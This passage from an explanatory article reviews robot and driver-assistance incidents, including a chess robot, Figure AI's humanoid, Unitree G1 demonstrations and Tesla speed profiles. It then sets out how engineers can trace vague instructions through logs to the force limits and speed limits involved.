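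The organisers relied on a rule for the players instead. According to IBTimes, Sergey Smagin, vice-president of the Chess Federation of Russia, told reporters that the boy had apparently broken safety rules by not waiting for the robot to finish. In AP's *Chess-playing robot breaks child's finger at Moscow event* (2022), the president of the Moscow federation points out that the robot had appeared at many earlier events without incident. But even 300 games without an injury would not rule out an injury rate of one in 100 games, and the rate could be higher among children who move quickly.

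The dispute over Figure AI's humanoid concerns the force of its impacts. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, sued in a federal court in California on November 21, 2025. According to Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*, Gruendel alleges that his tests of the Figure 02 robot produced impacts "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain", and he estimated the force at more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot narrowly missed an employee and cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door, and that the company had removed one safety feature because the chief engineer disliked its appearance.

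Figure attributes the dismissal to poor performance and calls the allegations falsehoods that it will discredit in court. Gadget Review's *The Steel-Door Warning* includes the company's full statement.

If Gruendel is right, the robot lacked adequate limits on speed and force, and no instruction was involved. But the published ratios are hard to check because they are given without units, contact area or body part. Under the pain-based industrial pressure limits, twenty times the threshold could mean 2,200 N/cm² on the face or 6,000 N/cm² on parts of the hand.

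Several incidents in 2026 involved humanoids in public places. In June, a Unitree G1 was demonstrating karate moves in Xinjiang, China, when it kicked a boy in the stomach. He was not seriously hurt, according to 24.hu's *Brutálisan hasba rúgott egy kisgyereket egy robot Kínában* (2026). The robot weighs about 32 kg and its joints can produce more than 100 N·m of torque, as Ta Nea's *Ρομπότ χτύπησε παιδί κατά τη διάρκεια επίδειξης* (2026) reports. Assuming a 60 cm leg, 100 N·m produces about 167 N at the foot even from a standstill. That exceeds the 110 N industrial limit for sustained contact with an adult's abdomen, and a swinging leg can hit much harder. The show needed a minimum separation distance, with the routine stopping whenever anyone came within kicking range.

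Ta Nea also describes an earlier accident in which another G1 lost its balance in front of an audience and hit a man in the face, making him bleed. A widely shared post blamed training that taught the robot to do whatever it takes to stand up. If that explanation is correct, the robot lacked a limit on contact force while recovering from a fall.

A restaurant accident near San Jose, California, comes closest to involving a vague word. In March 2026, a dancing robot at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant hit a table and scattered chopsticks and condiments. The company said, according to Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying*, that someone had brought the robot closer to the table than usual at a guest's request. Nothing suggests that the robot interpreted "closer". It was nearer the table but still danced with its full range of movement. It needed a limit on the size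 and speed of its movements based on the free space around it. Staff also struggled to restrain the robot, and it kept moving for another minute, so they either had no quick way to stop it or didn't use one.

A robot can also frighten someone without touching them. In Macau the same month, an elderly woman stopped on a narrow pavement to look at her phone and then noticed a humanoid behind her. She went to hospital as a precaution but had no physical injury, according to The Indian Express' *‘Tech needs manners’*. The operator said the robot was waiting for her to move and that its lights may have startled her when she turned. If so, the robot had sensed her and avoided a collision, but it lacked a comfort limit on how closely it could wait behind a person who hadn't seen it.

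No 2026 report of a household or care robot seems to describe an injury from a misread instruction. Mondaq's *Humanoid Robots In The Home*, a legal analysis from July 2026, treats misinterpreted commands and excessive grip as risks that makers should warn buyers about, not as recorded injuries. The lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, because robots that take spoken instructions have only recently entered homes and news reports rarely include the instruction or the force. The cause of an injury may also be hard to find. 1X's NEO humanoid works by itself about 60% to 70% of the time and a remote operator controls it the rest of the time, so investigators would need to know whether software or a person had interpreted "gently".

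### Driving modes without numbers

Tesla's driver-assistance software already uses vague words as settings, with speed profiles such as "Sloth", "Chill", "Hurry" and "Mad Max". A release note quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention* defines "Mad Max" as having "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than HURRY". This definition ranks the two profiles but gives no speed for either. It also combines two quantities, so a driver who chooses "Mad Max" for more speed also gets more lane changes.

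In October 2025, after people reported on social media that cars in this mode could exceed posted speed limits, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked Tesla for information. Shepardson (2025) quotes the agency as saying that the human behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving the vehicle. The driver is therefore responsible for the car's speed, even though the setting's name doesn't specify what that speed will be.

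Tesla decides what "Mad Max" means, so the software didn't misread the name. It is still unclear whether the posted speed is a hard limit in every profile. A tester could drive the same roads in each profile and record the mean and highest speeds relative to the posted limit. Tesla could publish those figures beside the profile names.

NHTSA's wider investigation of the same software deals with different errors. It covers 2.9 million cars, and by December 2025 the agency was looking into 62 complaints. Ott writes in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that the reports concern cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. Those could be failures of sensing or planning, and a better definition of "Hurry" wouldn't fix them.

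A petition alleges that Tesla's robotaxis drove too fast in active school zones. UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* reports that NHTSA opened a case on October 9, 2026, to decide whether to investigate. The evidence is three videos and four listed incidents, with no crashes or injuries. A school zone has a numerical limit, so no vague word is involved. If the allegation is true, either the car didn't recognise that the zone was active or its software didn't enforce the limit. Engineers could tell which from a log of the speed limit the software was using at the time.

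### Following the number through the system

An engineer can trace most calibration errors by following one instruction from the user's words to the robot's physical contact. For each movement, the robot should log the transcribed words, the chosen quantity and scale, the requested number, the number after any limits are applied, the motor command, the measured result and the user's reaction. The engineer should start at the earliest entry that doesn't follow sensibly from the one before it.

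Suppose a user says "pick up the egg gently" and the egg cracks. The log shows that the requested grip force was 4 N, that the limits did not change it, and that the measured force peaked at 9 N. If 4 N is reasonable for that egg and gripper, the fault is probably in the controller or the gripper. The engineer can repeat the grasp on a force sensor at half the closing speed. If a delay in stopping the gripper caused the extra 5 N, that excess should also halve, and the peak should fall to 6.5 N. If the peak stays at 9 N, the more likely cause is an error in converting the command to force.

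A symptom can have several causes, and some refusals are correct, such as when a pan is too heavy for the arm.

| Symptom | Likely step at fault | Measurement that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Crushed object | Starting number too high | The requested force is well above the measured minimum grasp force. |
| | Controller reacts too late | The peak exceeds the request, and the excess halves at half the closing speed. |
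| | Wrong quantity limited | Force is within its limit, but a pressure-sensitive film shows too much pressure at one spot. |
| Frightened user | Speed or distance set on the robot's scale | The measured speed or distance at the moment of alarm is outside that user's comfort limit. |
| | No limit on how quickly force builds up | The mean force is acceptable, but the force rises much faster than in strokes the user likes. |
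| | Noise, lights or an approach from behind | The user accepts the same speed and distance when the robot is quiet and in view. |
| Ignored adverb | Policy never learned the word | The requested force is the same with the adverb, with its opposite and with neither. |
| | Gripper or controller can't produce the difference | The requested forces differ, but the measured ones don't. |
| | Setting already close to a limit | The same words produce clear differences from a lower starting force. |
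| Refusal to act | Upper and lower limits conflict | The minimum grasp force plus its safety margin is above the maximum allowed force. |
| | Sensor error | A contact thermometer, scale or tape measure disagrees with the robot's reading. |
| | "Heavy" or "close" judged on the wrong scale | The object's measured weight and distance are within the robot's payload and reach, and no person has to lift it. |
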